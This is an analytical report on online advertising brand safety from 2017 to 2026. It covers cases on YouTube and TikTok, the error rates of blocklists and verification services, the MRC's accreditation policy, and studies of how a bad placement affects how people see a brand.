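The rule was aimed more at theft than at extremism. YouTube said it introduced the rule because people were uploading other creators' videos to earn money from them, and *YouTube Is Making it Harder for Fake Channels to Make Ad Money* (Huddleston, 2017) described it the same way. The rule also helped advertisers, because it gave Google some evidence about a channel before the channel earned any money.

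The threshold alone would have kept advertisements off the first 9 percent of the Islamic State video's 115,000 views. The reviewer would have decided whether advertisements ran on the rest. Like AdSense approval, the review did not cover later uploads.

### Videos of children, November 2017

The remedies had been in place for several months when The Times reported that major brands' ads were running on videos of children. The videos were lawful, and children had posted most of them innocently, but adults were leaving predatory comments on them. One video had 6.5 million views, according to Reuters' *Brands pull YouTube ads over images of children*. Lidl, Mars, Diageo and Mondelez, the maker of Cadbury chocolate, withdrew their ads from YouTube. A YouTube spokesman said that there "shouldn't be any ads running on this content".

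These advertisers had taken precautions too. Deutsche Bank said its agency had applied filters (Goodfellow, 2017, *Mars, Adidas and Lidl among brands that have pulled ads from YouTube*). HP blamed a "content misclassification" by Google. BT said it had tested Google's safety measures by hand 20,000 times, but admitted a small number of ads might still slip through.

Even 20,000 tests can easily miss a rare problem. BT did not explain how it chose them, but if they were a random sample and one placement in 100,000 was bad, BT would have had about an 82 percent chance of finding no bad placements. At that rate, a campaign of 100 million impressions would contain about 1,000 of them.

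The case also showed a weakness in approving a video only once. A reviewer who watched one of these videos on the day it was uploaded might have seen a child reviewing toys, with no comments, and approved it. Strangers added comments later, so Google needed either to keep checking the comments or to remove them.

YouTube's system for reporting obscene comments worked poorly. BBC reporters and volunteers from YouTube's "Trusted Flagger" programme found 28 comments directed at children that clearly broke the rules, and reported them through the public form. YouTube deleted five over several weeks, despite its promise to act within hours. It dealt with the other 23 only after the BBC sent it the full list, and then deleted all the accounts within 24 hours (Cassin, Subedar and Wendling, 2017, *Glitch in YouTube's tool for tracking obscene comments*). The volunteers said the form sometimes dropped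 the links to the comments, so staff could see which account had been reported but not the comment. YouTube denied that there was a technical fault.

YouTube had announced new measures two days before The Times published. Wright wrote in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that the company would turn off all comments on videos of minors where it saw predatory comments. Since June, YouTube had removed advertisements from 3 million videos under a rule against showing family entertainment characters in violent or offensive situations, and it had recently removed them from another 500,000.

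### The stricter rules of January 2018

Wojcicki's December post promised stricter criteria for advertising and more manual checking. Google would also increase the number of staff across the company working on content that might break its rules to "over 10,000 in 2018". Some publications reported this as 10,000 new jobs, but Streaming Media's *YouTube Will Grow Video Moderation Team to Over 10,000 in 2018* pointed out that the post did not say how many people already did the work. Even if all 10,000 had watched YouTube for eight hours a day, they would have seen 80,000 hours of video, or 14 percent of the 576,000 hours that users uploaded daily.

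YouTube therefore reduced the number of channels that could carry ads. On 16 January 2018, the date given by Tubefilter (2018), it raised the threshold to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous 12 months. New channels had to meet it immediately and existing ones by 20 February.

Google described the effect differently to advertisers and creators. Google (2018) assured advertisers that the remaining creators accounted for more than 95 percent of YouTube's reach for advertisers. YouTube (2018) told creators that 99 percent of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year, and that 90 percent had earned less than $2.50 in the previous month. It called the number of affected channels "significant" but did not give a figure.

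Ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $15 an hour also costs $2.50. If the creator's $2.50 was the usual 55 percent of the revenue, Google kept about $2.05, so a ten-minute check each month would have cost more than Google earned from nine in ten of these channels. YouTube said it wanted to keep out spammers and impersonators, and did not mention the cost of reviewing. But the threshold removed the channels whose revenue least justified the cost of a check, and reduced advertisers' reach by less than 5 percent.

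The requirement of 4,000 hours of viewing within a year would not necessarily have kept ads off the Islamic State video. If 115,000 people had watched it for an average of just over two minutes and five seconds in that time, that video alone would have met the requirement. The owner would also have needed 1,000 subscribers and Google's approval.

Google called the new measures "hard-to-game". Complex's *YouTube Pisses Off Smaller Creators With Update to Monetization Requirements* (2018) reported that creators were soon proposing "sub 4 sub", in which small channels subscribe to one another. An executive at the media-buying company GroupM expected fraudsters to adapt with fake views and subscribers (Netto, in *Grading YouTube's Latest Brand-Safety Safeguards*). YouTube admitted that the rule dealt with small channels and that one large channel could still damage the company's standing with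 advertisers.

### Checking the popular videos by hand

Google made a more fundamental change to Google Preferred, which had selected channels for their popularity. It said that people would review the channels by hand and that ads would run only on videos "verified to meet our ad-friendly guidelines". It expected to finish the reviews by mid-February in the United States and by the end of March elsewhere. This was the closest YouTube came to pre-approval, although the approval came from Google's reviewers rather than from advertisers.

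Netto objected that Preferred covered only the top 5 percent of YouTube's content and that Google was protecting its most profitable product first. She would have started with sensitive subjects such as child safety. She estimated that vetting everything might take 200,000 people, since vetting Preferred would take 10,000. But those 10,000 were staff across Google, and not all of them were assigned to Preferred. Her total is also nearly three times the 72,000 people it would take to watch every upload in full. Her objection to Google's priorities does not depend on this estimate, and it is strong because the extremist videos of 2017 had not been on YouTube's most popular channels.

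Google also promised advertisers a choice of three suitability levels, as well as reports from outside companies. Integral Ad Science was already testing such reports on YouTube, and DoubleVerify was to follow. Netto noted that these companies still could not block an advertisement before it appeared. Their reports could check Google's account of its placements, but only afterwards. The Counter Extremism Project's *YouTube Moves To Undermine Its Program Protecting Advertisers From Extremist Videos*, citing the Wall Street Journal, claims that YouTube later changed its contracts to stop auditors telling clients when their advertisements had run in videos with hate speech and other sensitive material. The project campaigns against extremism online and has long criticised the company.

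More human review did not always lead to better decisions, and YouTube's reviewers had approved National Action's videos. William McCants, who advised YouTube on counterterrorism policy, told MPs in March 2018 that Google checked its reviewers every week, but against overall standards, according to the Home Affairs Select Committee's *Hate crime and its violent consequences* (2018). A reviewer who judged 99 videos in 100 correctly could do well on that check even if the hundredth came from a terrorist group. McCants said that specialists who knew National Action's symbols would now review its videos, an improvement that depended on human knowledge rather than better software.

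### What creators lost

Creators called the loss of advertising that began in 2017 the "Adpocalypse". Some lost income because advertisers had left, and others because YouTube's software judged their videos unsuitable. Tubefilter reported that as early as March 2017, YouTube was reminding creators how to appeal if they thought it had wrongly removed ads from a video.

An appeal could correct the decision but might not recover the lost money, and news videos would lose the most. A video with 100,000 views, each with an advertisement, would earn its creator $760 at $7.60 per 1,000 views. If 70 percent of those views came before YouTube granted the appeal, the creator would lose $532.

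Human judgement thus came late both for advertisers who found bad placements and for creators whose videos were wrongly flagged. Every time Google made the software stricter, it shifted some of the harm from advertisers to creators. Small creators also had the least to gain from appealing, because the few dollars at stake might not be worth the time.

### CNN's 300 advertisers, April 2018

In April 2018, two months after YouTube applied the new threshold to existing channels, CNN reported that advertisements from more than 300 companies and organisations had run on channels promoting white nationalism, Nazism, paedophilia, conspiracy theories and North Korean propaganda. The advertisers included Amazon, Netflix, Hershey, five American government agencies and the Jewish National Fund, whose advertisement ran on an antisemitic video.

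Many of the companies told CNN they had used YouTube's filter for sensitive subjects. The New York Times said its advertisements should have appeared only on a list of sites it had approved, and that YouTube seemed not to have categorised the videos properly. Hershey's controls should have kept its advertisements off all political and news programming. These two advertisers were using two of the strictest controls available.

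A joint advertisement for Nissan and Disney ran on a video in which David Duke, the former Ku Klux Klan leader, talked about racial differences. The video already had an offensive-content warning, and YouTube had disabled sharing on it. Under the policy that Walker had announced the previous June, videos with such a warning were not supposed to carry advertisements. If it was the same kind of warning, YouTube had already flagged the video correctly, but its advertising system failed to exclude it.

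The video was on the channel of Brian Ruhe, who described himself to CNN as a Nazi. He confirmed that the channel had been earning money from advertising. The threshold could not have fully protected advertisers, because CNN found that advertisements could run on videos even if their channels were not earning money, as had happened with the Combat 18 video.

YouTube deleted Ruhe's channel and stopped a second one from earning money, according to MarTech's *YouTube ads found on extremist content channels, reigniting company's brand safety issues*. YouTube said it removed advertisements when it found them on unsuitable videos. Abrams (2018) observed in *Ads From Hundreds of Major Companies Have Been Placed on Extremist Videos* that the company did not address how the latest failures had occurred. Nissan and Under Armour suspended their advertising.

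CNN's count measures how many advertisers were affected, but not how often their ads were misplaced. A company with one misplaced impression counts the same as a company with thousands, and CNN did not know how many impressions YouTube had sold. The count also doesn't show whether YouTube was doing better or worse than in 2017. But a newsroom looking for extremist channels could still find misplaced ads that the advertisers had missed despite their filters and reports.

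### Comments again, February 2019

In February 2019 a YouTube user, Matt Watson, posted a video showing predatory comments on videos of young children. The Times and the BBC had reported similar comments 15 months earlier. Arab News' *Nestle, AT&T pull YouTube ads over pedophile concerns* (2019) also credits a report by the magazine Wired. Nestlé stopped advertising on YouTube, and Disney reportedly did too, according to Bergen, De Vynck and Palmeri's *Disney, Epic Games Pull YouTube Ads After Blogger Makes 'Pedophilia Ring' Claim* (2019). AT&T, which had returned to YouTube the month before, left again.

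YouTube first said it would limit or remove advertisements on videos of minors that attracted inappropriate comments, even if the videos were innocent. Jessica Ballinger, whose family's channel had 1.2 million subscribers, complained that YouTube had done this to several of their videos. Tubefilter's *YouTube Disables Comments On Tens Of Millions Of Videos Featuring Kids* (2019) reports that YouTube confirmed to her that a video suitable for advertisers could lose its advertisements because of its comments. The rule protected advertisers quickly, but it penalized creators for strangers' comments, so anyone could have hurt a channel by leaving an inappropriate one.

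Less than a week later, on 28 February, YouTube switched off comments on tens of millions of videos showing minors. *YouTube Hopes to Silence Child Predators by Shuttering Comments on Videos* (Newcomb, 2019) reported the company's explanation that the videos "could be subject to predatory behavior". YouTube also introduced a classifier that it said caught twice as many predatory comments as the old one. It passed the human checking to a small number of creators, who could keep their comments if they actively moderated them as well as using YouTube's tools.

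Removing comments was a crude remedy, but unlike the others, it stopped strangers from changing the page after YouTube had judged the video, so the judgement stayed valid for longer. It also took away one of the ways creators talked to their audience, though the great majority of them had done nothing wrong.

By June, YouTube had reported removing more than 800,000 videos for breaking its child-safety rules in the first quarter of 2019, most of them before they had ten views. Videos removed that early can have shown very few advertisements. But most of the videos that Watson and The Times had complained about broke no rule, so the figure does not include them.

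### The settings in 2026

Google's "Video Ad Safety Promise" now keeps all advertisements off the most controversial material, such as terrorist acts, nudity and recent sensitive events. Advertisers can add their own exclusions. Those with very strict guidelines can select "limited inventory", which also avoids moderate profanity and sexual suggestiveness but, according to Google's *About content suitability*, excludes some of YouTube's most popular music videos. Google also stops advertisers from building campaigns around some hateful terms, though The Markup's *Google has a secret blocklist that hides YouTube hate videos from advertisers* (2021) found that Google had missed dozens of others.

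Google tells advertisers in *About content exclusions for Video campaigns* that it applies the exclusions to the best of its ability but "can't guarantee that all related content will be excluded".

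## How often blocklists and verification get it wrong (2018–2026)

A filter can make two kinds of mistake. It can let a bad page through (a false negative), so that an advertisement runs beside content the advertiser would have refused. It can also block a good page (a false positive), so that the advertiser loses a reader and the publisher loses a bid. Google's warning that it cannot guarantee its exclusions concerns only false negatives.

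With a word list, reducing one error usually increases the other. The table shows what three versions of a list would do to seven invented pages. Each version adds words to the previous one.

| Page | Would the advertiser refuse it? | "beheading" | adds "attack" | adds "kills" and "shoot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A video titled "Beheading of a soldier" | Yes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A forum post urging an attack on a mosque | Yes | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |
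| A post praising a man who "kills" migrants | Yes | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
| A recruitment film titled "A summer with my brothers" | Yes | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| A match report about a team's attack | No | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |
| A recipe warning that hot water "kills" yeast | No | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
| A guide to when to shoot landscapes | No | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
| **Bad pages let through** | | 3 | 2 | 1 |
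| **Good pages blocked** | | 0 | 1 | 3 |

All three versions miss the recruitment film because its title doesn't reveal what it is. The table also understates the harm to good pages, because most sites have far more harmless articles than bad ones.

The yeast example comes from FouAnalytics (2026), whose software shows a reviewer each matched word with the ten words on either side and the page's address. The reviewer then decides whether the match matters. At five seconds a match and $15 an hour, checking 10,000 matches would cost about $208. The software does not scan images or video, and the advertisement has already run by the time anyone reads the match.

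### Good pages blocked

During the pandemic, advertisers added "coronavirus" and "Covid-19" to their blocklists. Allan (2026) reports in *Advertiser blocklists spread during pandemic and have only got worse* that this kept advertising away from reports of government briefings and even weather forecasts. Allan heads Newsworks, which promotes Britain's news publishers to advertisers and so has an interest in the issue. Newsworks forecast at the time that the lists would cost publishers as much as £50 million, but Allan does not say what they eventually lost. The government wrote to the 100 largest advertisers in response to the complaint.

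The lists kept growing because advertisers add words and rarely remove them. A publisher recently showed Newsworks one advertiser's list of 34,000 words in 22 languages. Allan compares this with the vocabulary of an average adult, but if the words are spread evenly, there are only about 1,500 per language. Even a list of that length can block many harmless articles if it includes ordinary words. The words Newsworks finds most often include "joint", "stock", "strip" and "crash", and Allan has also seen "grandma" and "Manchester".

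Blocklists are particularly bad for football coverage, since reporters can hardly describe a match without "attack", "shot", "hit" or "strike". Allan reports that lists wrongly blocked 45 percent of the Euro 2024 final coverage published by Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express. The figure comes from Mantis, Reach's own brand-safety product. Reach has two reasons to publicise a high number, since it loses money when lists block its pages and makes money when advertisers replace the lists with Mantis.

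Verification companies also have an interest in making word lists look bad. Engage's *Oltre le keyword* (2026) reports that keyword lists blocked 70 percent of safe impressions in a test by Integral Ad Science, which sells software that classifies pages by context instead. The result must depend heavily on which list the company tested and on which pages.

The best-known estimate of lost revenue is $2.8 billion for American news publishers in 2019, when they earned $12 billion from digital advertising. The estimate comes from a 2020 report by CHEQ, which was then selling its own alternative to word lists. Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026) repeat it in a peer-reviewed paper, *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, but did not measure revenue themselves.

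The revenue lost to blocking is hard to measure because a blocked page usually still sells its ad space. Suppose four advertisers would bid CPMs of $6, $5, $2 and $1 for space on a match report in a first-price auction. The publisher would receive $6, but only $2 if the two highest bidders have "attack" on their blocklists. Its records would show an ordinary sale at $2, so estimating the loss requires guessing the missing bids. Publishers have the same difficulty with Google's topic exclusions, which they notice only through lower prices or unsold space, according to *Explaining content themes* (Rijo, 2026).

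Some missing bids are deliberate. Google lets advertisers exclude "News (sensitive)", which covers crime, accidents and natural disasters, and an airline may select it to keep its ads away from reports of a plane crash. An estimated error rate that counts such choices as mistakes will be too high. Many buyers seem content with their settings. In a poll by The News Alliance, which campaigns for advertising in news, 47 percent of agencies and 42 percent of advertisers said they would not relax them.

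### Three companies, one set of articles

Verification companies claim to do better than word lists by using software that classifies the whole text of a page. Smith and colleagues tested this claim on news ratings from DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Oracle. Some publishers load these ratings into Google's advertising server, and the ratings then appear in the page's code. The researchers' crawler read this code for 4,352 articles on popular news sites and found ratings for 3,219.

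At least one company had rated 44 percent of those articles unsafe. The share was 52 percent on general and breaking-news sites and 33 percent on sites about particular subjects, such as business.

| Company | Safety categories | Articles rated | Rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral Ad Science | 29 | 1,666 | 895 (54%) |
| DoubleVerify | 17 | 1,261 | 448 (36%) |
| Oracle | 10 | 1,053 | 234 (22%) |

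The percentages are not strictly comparable because the companies mostly rated different sites. They also overstate how much advertising the articles lost. Integral Ad Science usually gives no overall rating, so the researchers counted an article as unsafe if it was rated above the lowest risk level in any category. An advertiser that avoids only adult content would still have bid on most of these articles.

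The disagreements between the companies are more telling. Where two companies had rated the same article, they disagreed 23 percent of the time. Where all three had, they disagreed 42 percent of the time, although all 89 of those articles came from Forbes. Some agreement is luck, since two raters who call nearly everything safe will usually agree. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, allows for this:

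α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An α of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers generally want at least 0.8, and accept 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify disagreed on 37.2 percent of the 94 Forbes articles that both had rated, and their α was 0.19. That α implies that random ratings in the same proportions would have produced disagreement on about 46 percent. Oracle and DoubleVerify agreed most, with an α of 0.53.

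Disagreement also sets a minimum for the error rate. If an article is either safe or unsafe for a given advertiser, one of two companies that disagree about it must be wrong. Oracle and Integral Ad Science disagreed on 30 percent of the 329 articles that only they had rated, so at least one of them was wrong on 15 percent or more. This assumes they were answering the same question, and their categories differ. But they also disagreed when the categories matched, agreeing on four of the 31 articles that at least one of them had marked as hate speech.

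The researchers read some of the articles and found both kinds of error. Integral Ad Science gave an article about a Samsung phone update a high risk rating for drugs. Oracle marked a New Yorker article on Black identity as crime. DoubleVerify did not mark an article about the exploding Hezbollah pagers under death and injury, although the article reported nine dead and 2,750 injured. Nobody had labelled all the articles by hand, so the researchers could not calculate how often each company makes each error.

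### Google's list of hate terms

In 2021 The Markup tested a blocklist that Google used when suggesting YouTube videos to advertisers. Advertisers could type a phrase into Google Ads to find videos to advertise on, but Google suggested none for blocked phrases. The reporters tried 86 hate-related terms, compiled with the help of experts. Google blocked only 18, such as "KKK", while "White power" brought up millions of videos, according to Marketing Brew's *Google's Blocklist Full of Questionable Holes* (2021). The reporters got around all but three of the blocks they met, for example by typing "WhitePride" as one word, according to their own account, *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021).

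Google replied that "no ads ever ran against this content on YouTube" because it had other layers of protection, according to Business Insider. The reporters tested a planning tool, so their count does not show how many advertisements ran beside hateful videos. One reporter did see advertisements on videos the tool had suggested for "Whitegenocide", but described those videos as more mainstream.

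After The Markup's investigation, Google blocked more of the 86 terms but left 14 unblocked, including the neo-Nazi symbol "black sun", according to *How We Discovered Google's Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021).

The reporters then tried 62 terms about social and racial justice. Google blocked about a third of them, including "Black Lives Matter", but allowed "White lives matter". After the reporters pointed out the contradiction, Google blocked "White lives matter" and kept its ban on the justice terms. It also blocked more justice terms, including "Black excellence" and "antiracism", which raised the total from about 20 to at least 50, according to The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021). Google now let fewer hateful phrases through but blocked more harmless ones, much as the longer lists did in the invented example.

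Advertisers could still reach creators who used the blocked terms by targeting an audience instead of a phrase, so Marketing Brew's conclusion that these creators could not earn advertising revenue goes further than the evidence. But advertisers that wanted to support them had lost the simplest way to find them.

### Paid filters and explicit pages

In 2024 an advertiser doubted assurances from its agency, DSP and verification company that its campaigns were completely safe. Its head of media asked Adalytics, which researches ad placements, to check. Adalytics found the ads on pages with sexually explicit titles, although the advertiser was paying for a pre-bid filter, word blocking and checks after the sale.

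Adalytics (2024), in *"AI" brand safety technology*, then looked at other advertisers on similar pages, many of which were on Fandom, a host of fan-written encyclopaedias. It found dozens of brands, including Procter & Gamble, Microsoft and Mercedes-Benz, on pages with titles such as "Decapitation" and "Child pornography". One page repeated a racist slur 5,861 times. Many of the ads carried code from DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science, and Fandom's pages ran code from both companies before each auction.

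The code does not prove that a safety filter was switched on, because the same companies also measure fraud and whether advertisements were visible. But some advertisements contained labels such as "maxDoubleVerifyBrandSafety", and several brands confirmed they were paying for filters. Adalytics makes no claim about how common the problem was, because it started from objectionable pages and looked at which advertisements loaded, as The Times had done in 2017.

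Some of the pages were encyclopaedia entries on subjects such as wartime atrocities, which some advertisers would accept. Others had offensive words in their titles, so a short word list would have caught them. One marketer told Adalytics that the technology "does not seem to be doing any page level scanning". The companies may have missed these pages because they applied a single rating to a site that is mostly about games and television, but Adalytics did not establish the cause.

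Another marketer complained that their company could not check its exposure because neither its buying platforms nor its safety suppliers reported individual page addresses by default. This became a political issue in early 2025, when Adalytics published a report on major brands' advertisements beside explicit material. The report cited notifications of child sexual abuse material from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects such reports. According to FouAnalytics, the advertisements ran beside explicit content on the sites, which does not show that they ran beside the abuse material itself.

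Senators demanded explanations from Amazon, Google and the verification companies that February. Amazon said it had blocked the sites and refunded the advertisers, and announced plans to report individual pages rather than only sites. DoubleVerify also extended its page-level reporting. Like YouTube's video-level reports, these page-level reports help only if somebody reads them. The account of the companies' replies comes from a press release by FouAnalytics, which sells a competing service.

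### Filler graded as premium

Advertisers can also buy worthless space when a filter works as designed. One example is "AI slop", cheap machine-generated articles made mainly to attract advertising. In July 2026 the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body that certifies advertising companies, estimated that slop received between 1.3 and 2.4 percent of programmatic spending on the open web in the first quarter of 2026 (TAG, 2026). The estimate was part of a benchmark run with the Association of National Advertisers.

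AI slop scored better than clean pages on the usual measures of quality. Its rate of fraudulent traffic was 0.05 percent, against 0.32 percent for clean pages, and 77.2 percent of its advertisements were visible, against 74.9 percent. After the analysts adjusted for whether the advertisements could be measured, more than 70 percent of slop was graded as premium. Slop also cost more, with an adjusted CPM of $7.08 against $6.15 for clean pages, according to PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades 70% of the time*.

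The premium grade came from measures of fraud, visibility and measurability, none of which takes account of what a page says, so an illustration in Rijo's explainer on brand safety is misleading when it shows safety filters stamping bad pages as premium. Safety filters have a separate weakness, since a recipe invented by a machine contains no violence or hate for them to find. According to the Alliance for Audited Media's *What Advertisers and Publishers Should Know about the New Study*, people often build such pages to get past verification.

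The study's shares are not fully consistent. EMARKETER's *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising* reports that 88 percent of slop is also "made-for-advertising" content, meaning pages that exist mainly to carry advertisements. But 88 percent of the upper estimate is 2.1 percent of spending, which is more than the 1.1 percent the benchmark gave for all made-for-advertising content. Either the lower estimate is closer to the truth or the 88 percent measures something other than spending.

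### What a company may call brand safety

In October 2025, the MRC, which audits these services, decided that "brand safety" was a misleading name for some of them. *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations* (Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes property-level verification, which uses keywords and other text to classify a site or page, from content-level brand safety, which also analyses images, video and sound. Companies had been selling property-level verification as "brand safety", although the 2012 guidelines behind its accreditation gave no assurance about pictures or sound.

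The policy gave companies six months, until April 2026, to stop describing text-only services as brand safety. After that, the MRC would no longer accredit companies that did so. Companies with text-only services also have to tell customers that the services ignore images, video and audio, how often they revisit pages, what errors to expect, and when a page without a rating takes the rating of its whole site. That last disclosure could have helped the advertisers on Fandom, who had no way to tell whether anyone had rated the individual pages.

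The new name would have helped them less. DoubleVerify had advertised its accreditation for "property-level brand safety and suitability". The policy bars "brand safety" from such descriptions but still permits "suitability" with the right disclaimers, and few marketers are likely to notice the difference. The worst Fandom pages were also plain text, which a property-level service is supposed to handle.

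The policy also depends on companies wanting the accreditation. The MRC admits that few had developed content-level services and submitted them for audit, and several of those that did have since left. Meta gave up its content-level accreditation for Facebook and Instagram in 2025, months after receiving it (EMARKETER, *Meta withdraws from Media Rating Council brand safety audits*). The MRC revoked the accreditation of GumGum, an advertising technology company (Media Rating Council, *MRC Accreditation Updates*, 2025), because GumGum had discontinued its audits, and refused Snap a first accreditation for the same reason (Daily Research News Online).

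YouTube kept its accreditation. According to Google, the accreditation covers advertisements that play in YouTube's videos, the suitability controls and a metric called the "Advertiser Safety Error Rate". It does not cover the outside sites on which Google also runs video advertisements. In a statement published as Adalytics' *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, Ron Pinelli of the MRC conceded that the council's notices did not mention this exclusion and needed to be more explicit.

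### TikTok in Spain, November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es reported that well-known brands were advertising among TikTok posts that exploited children. Its journalists had scrolled through TikTok's recommended videos for two hours on the morning of 5 November. *Cuidado con dónde te anuncias en TikTok* (2026) lists 21 advertisements from companies including Samsung, Banco Santander and Colgate.

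According to the organisation, these advertisements came immediately before or after child abuse videos, posts by accounts that sold such material, or posts on which adults were sexually harassing children in the comments. Some press reports mentioned only the abuse videos. An Adobe advertisement, for example, followed a girl's own video that had dozens of harassing comments. The Times had found the same problem on YouTube in November 2017.

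The 21 advertisements do not show how often this happens to ordinary users, because the journalists used an account whose history had led TikTok's software to recommend this material (El Español, *Moeve y Santander, primeras empresas españolas en retirar su publicidad en TikTok*, 2026). But the placements would occur on accounts like this one, and agency staff looking at their own feeds would probably never have seen them.

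Santander and the energy company Moeve suspended their advertising until TikTok proved it could detect and remove the material. ABC Color's *Fuga de publicidad en TikTok tras la denuncia de contenido* (2026) reports that the retailers El Corte Inglés and Eroski also stopped advertising, and that Spanish prosecutors had filed a complaint against TikTok in Madrid. Digiday's *Advertisers suspend TikTok activity in response to Spanish CSAM investigation* reports that three clients of the agency Mediaplus Equmedia had paused and would probably stay away until 2027.

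TikTok told advertisers that its software examined keywords, images, captions and audio, and either removed suspect uploads or passed them to staff. It said it had removed more content after the reports. An earlier part of the investigation gives reason to doubt how well this worked. Maldita.es had reported 50 explicit abuse videos with a total of 8.9 million views, and TikTok removed five and restricted 13 for users in Spain, according to Infobae's *Una investigación española detecta mil vídeos de abuso infantil en TikTok* (2026). The other 32 stayed up. TikTok was responsible for this delay because it had already received the complaint.

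Detection had changed little since 2017:

| | YouTube, February 2017 | TikTok, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the placements | Reporters at The Times | Journalists at Maldita.es |
| How they looked | Opened extremist videos and websites and noted the advertisements | Scrolled through a feed that had learned to recommend the material |
| Where the advertisement was | On the video or page itself | Before or after the post in the feed |
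| What advertisers did at first | A few paused, and no large group followed for a month | At least four large Spanish companies had stopped by the day the findings on advertising appeared |

As in 2017, the journalists had the advantage of starting from the bad content. Advertisers reacted faster in 2026, perhaps because child abuse is less open to dispute than extremist speech, or because the Spanish government was already asking the data-protection agency to consider suspending TikTok. AdExchanger observed that by about 20 November, TikTok's assurances had done little to bring advertisers back.

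## What a bad placement costs an advertiser (2017–2026)

The companies that left YouTube in 2017 and TikTok in 2026 acted as though customers would hold the placements against them. Some may have had a reason unrelated to customers. A hospice charity, for example, can refuse to pay a neo-Nazi group even if nobody would find out. But advertisers also pay for filters and lists because they believe a bad placement loses them goodwill or sales. Researchers have tested that belief since 2017.

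A bad placement could hurt a brand if people see its advertisement beside the content, or if people who never saw it there read about it afterwards. This matters for oversight because filters and lists address the first problem, while the second usually starts with a reporter.

### Before the video starts

In *Brand safety*, Bellman, Abdelmoety and colleagues (2018) recreated the YouTube placements in a laboratory. They showed 200 Americans, aged 19 to 79, eight short videos each: two neutral, two violent, two sexual and two extremist. The extremist videos concerned Islamic State but showed no graphic violence. Some came from CNN or Al Jazeera and others from a research archive of videos that YouTube had removed. An unskippable seven-second advertisement ran before each video. After the last video, the participants answered questions about the advertisements.

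| Measure | Before neutral videos | Before violent videos | Before extremist videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the brand without help | 25.0% | 23.5% | 21.3% |
| Named the brand when given the type of product | 50.0% | 45.8% | 49.0% |
| Picked the brand from a list | 70.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| Liking for the advertisement (1–6) | 4.50 | 4.43 | 4.52 |
| Attitude to the brand (1–6) | 4.44 | 4.39 | 4.53 |
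| Intention to buy | 37.7% | 33.5% | 37.9% |

None of the six measures differed significantly between advertisements shown before extremist videos and those shown before neutral ones. Attitudes to the brand were slightly better with the extremist videos. The same questions showed clear differences between the advertisements themselves, so they could detect some effects. However, brand recognition was seven percentage points lower after an extremist video than after a neutral one, and a sample of 200 people may be too small to show whether a gap of that size is real.

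The result may have occurred because viewers saw the whole advertisement before the video began. Bellman and colleagues describe earlier television research by Bushman, which found that when advertisements ran in breaks during violent or sexual programmes, people remembered them less well and chose fewer discount coupons for the advertised brands. Bellman and colleagues did not test advertisements in the middle of a video, and their laboratory might not have reproduced the television result there either. Companies including Google, Facebook and television networks sponsored their research. Bellman and colleagues argue that the sponsors' competing interests kept any one of them from influencing it.

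### On the same screen

In *Brands in Unsafe Places*, Grewal, Vana and Stephen (2025) came to a different conclusion using a different method. They gave online participants a screenshot with an advertisement and some offensive or sensitive content together, then asked them straight away to rate the brand from 1 to 7. The main results were:

| Content and advertiser | Participants | Rating beside the content | Rating in the comparison group | Difference |
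|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook post on vaping and health; invented clothing brand | 296 | 3.78 | 4.25 (no post beside it) | 0.47 |
| Twitter post on antisemitism; AT&T | 299 | 3.90 | 4.80 (post about Hanukkah) | 0.90 |
| Video on vaping at children's concerts; invented clothing brand | 397 | 3.42 | 4.15 (coffee-shop video) | 0.73 |
| David Duke's video; Nissan and Disney | 327, in three groups | 3.80 | 4.49 (advertisement alone) | 0.69 |
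| Video on cannabis; invented family restaurant | 537, in four groups | 4.25 | 4.69 (white-noise video) | 0.44 |

CNN had found this Nissan and Disney advertisement on Duke's video. A third group in that experiment saw the advertisement on a sombre video about racism in medicine and the deaths of mothers, and rated Nissan at 4.47, almost the same as people who saw the advertisement alone. Viewers penalised Nissan for appearing with a former Ku Klux Klan leader but not for appearing with a sombre subject. At least by this measure, an advertiser gains nothing by blocking sombre videos as well.

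The vaping post seems to contradict this, since a post about health risks is also merely unpleasant. But the comparison group saw no neighbouring post, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the post's subject from the effect of having any post nearby.

The cannabis experiment included a second version of the restaurant, with a slogan about "midnight munchies" and an audience of young recreational smokers. Its rating was 4.21 beside the cannabis video and 4.26 beside white noise. This weakly supports the idea of brand suitability, under which each advertiser sets its own limits. The difference in ratings between the two restaurants was not statistically significant, though the difference in trust was.

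These drops are large for a single look at a screenshot, and the method probably exaggerates them because participants had little else to look at and rated the brand within moments. Someone scrolling through a feed may hardly notice the pairing. The experiments also did not retest participants a week later or measure actual purchases.

Grewal and colleagues attribute most of the harm to lost trust in the brand, because people who saw the bad placement trusted the brand less, and those who trusted it less also rated it lower. But they measured trust with a single question asked alongside the rating, so the two answers may partly reflect the same feeling.

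Researchers also disagree about whether people blame the advertiser for a bad placement. In 2018 CHEQ, which sold an alternative to word lists, ran a study with the media-buying group IPG. According to CHEQ's *The Brand Safety Effect*, the study randomly assigned people to safe or unsafe content and showed them advertisements for BMW or Hulu. Research Live (2018) reported the headline result, that consumers assume every placement is intentional and become 2.8 times less willing to associate with the brand. *Spillover Effects of Brand Safety Violations in Social Media*, an academic paper, reports two experiments in which people also blamed the advertiser and were more willing to criticise it to others, but only when they found the advertisement intrusive. Grewal and colleagues asked participants whether the brand, the website or the algorithm was responsible for the placement, and the unsafe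 video made no significant difference to the answers.

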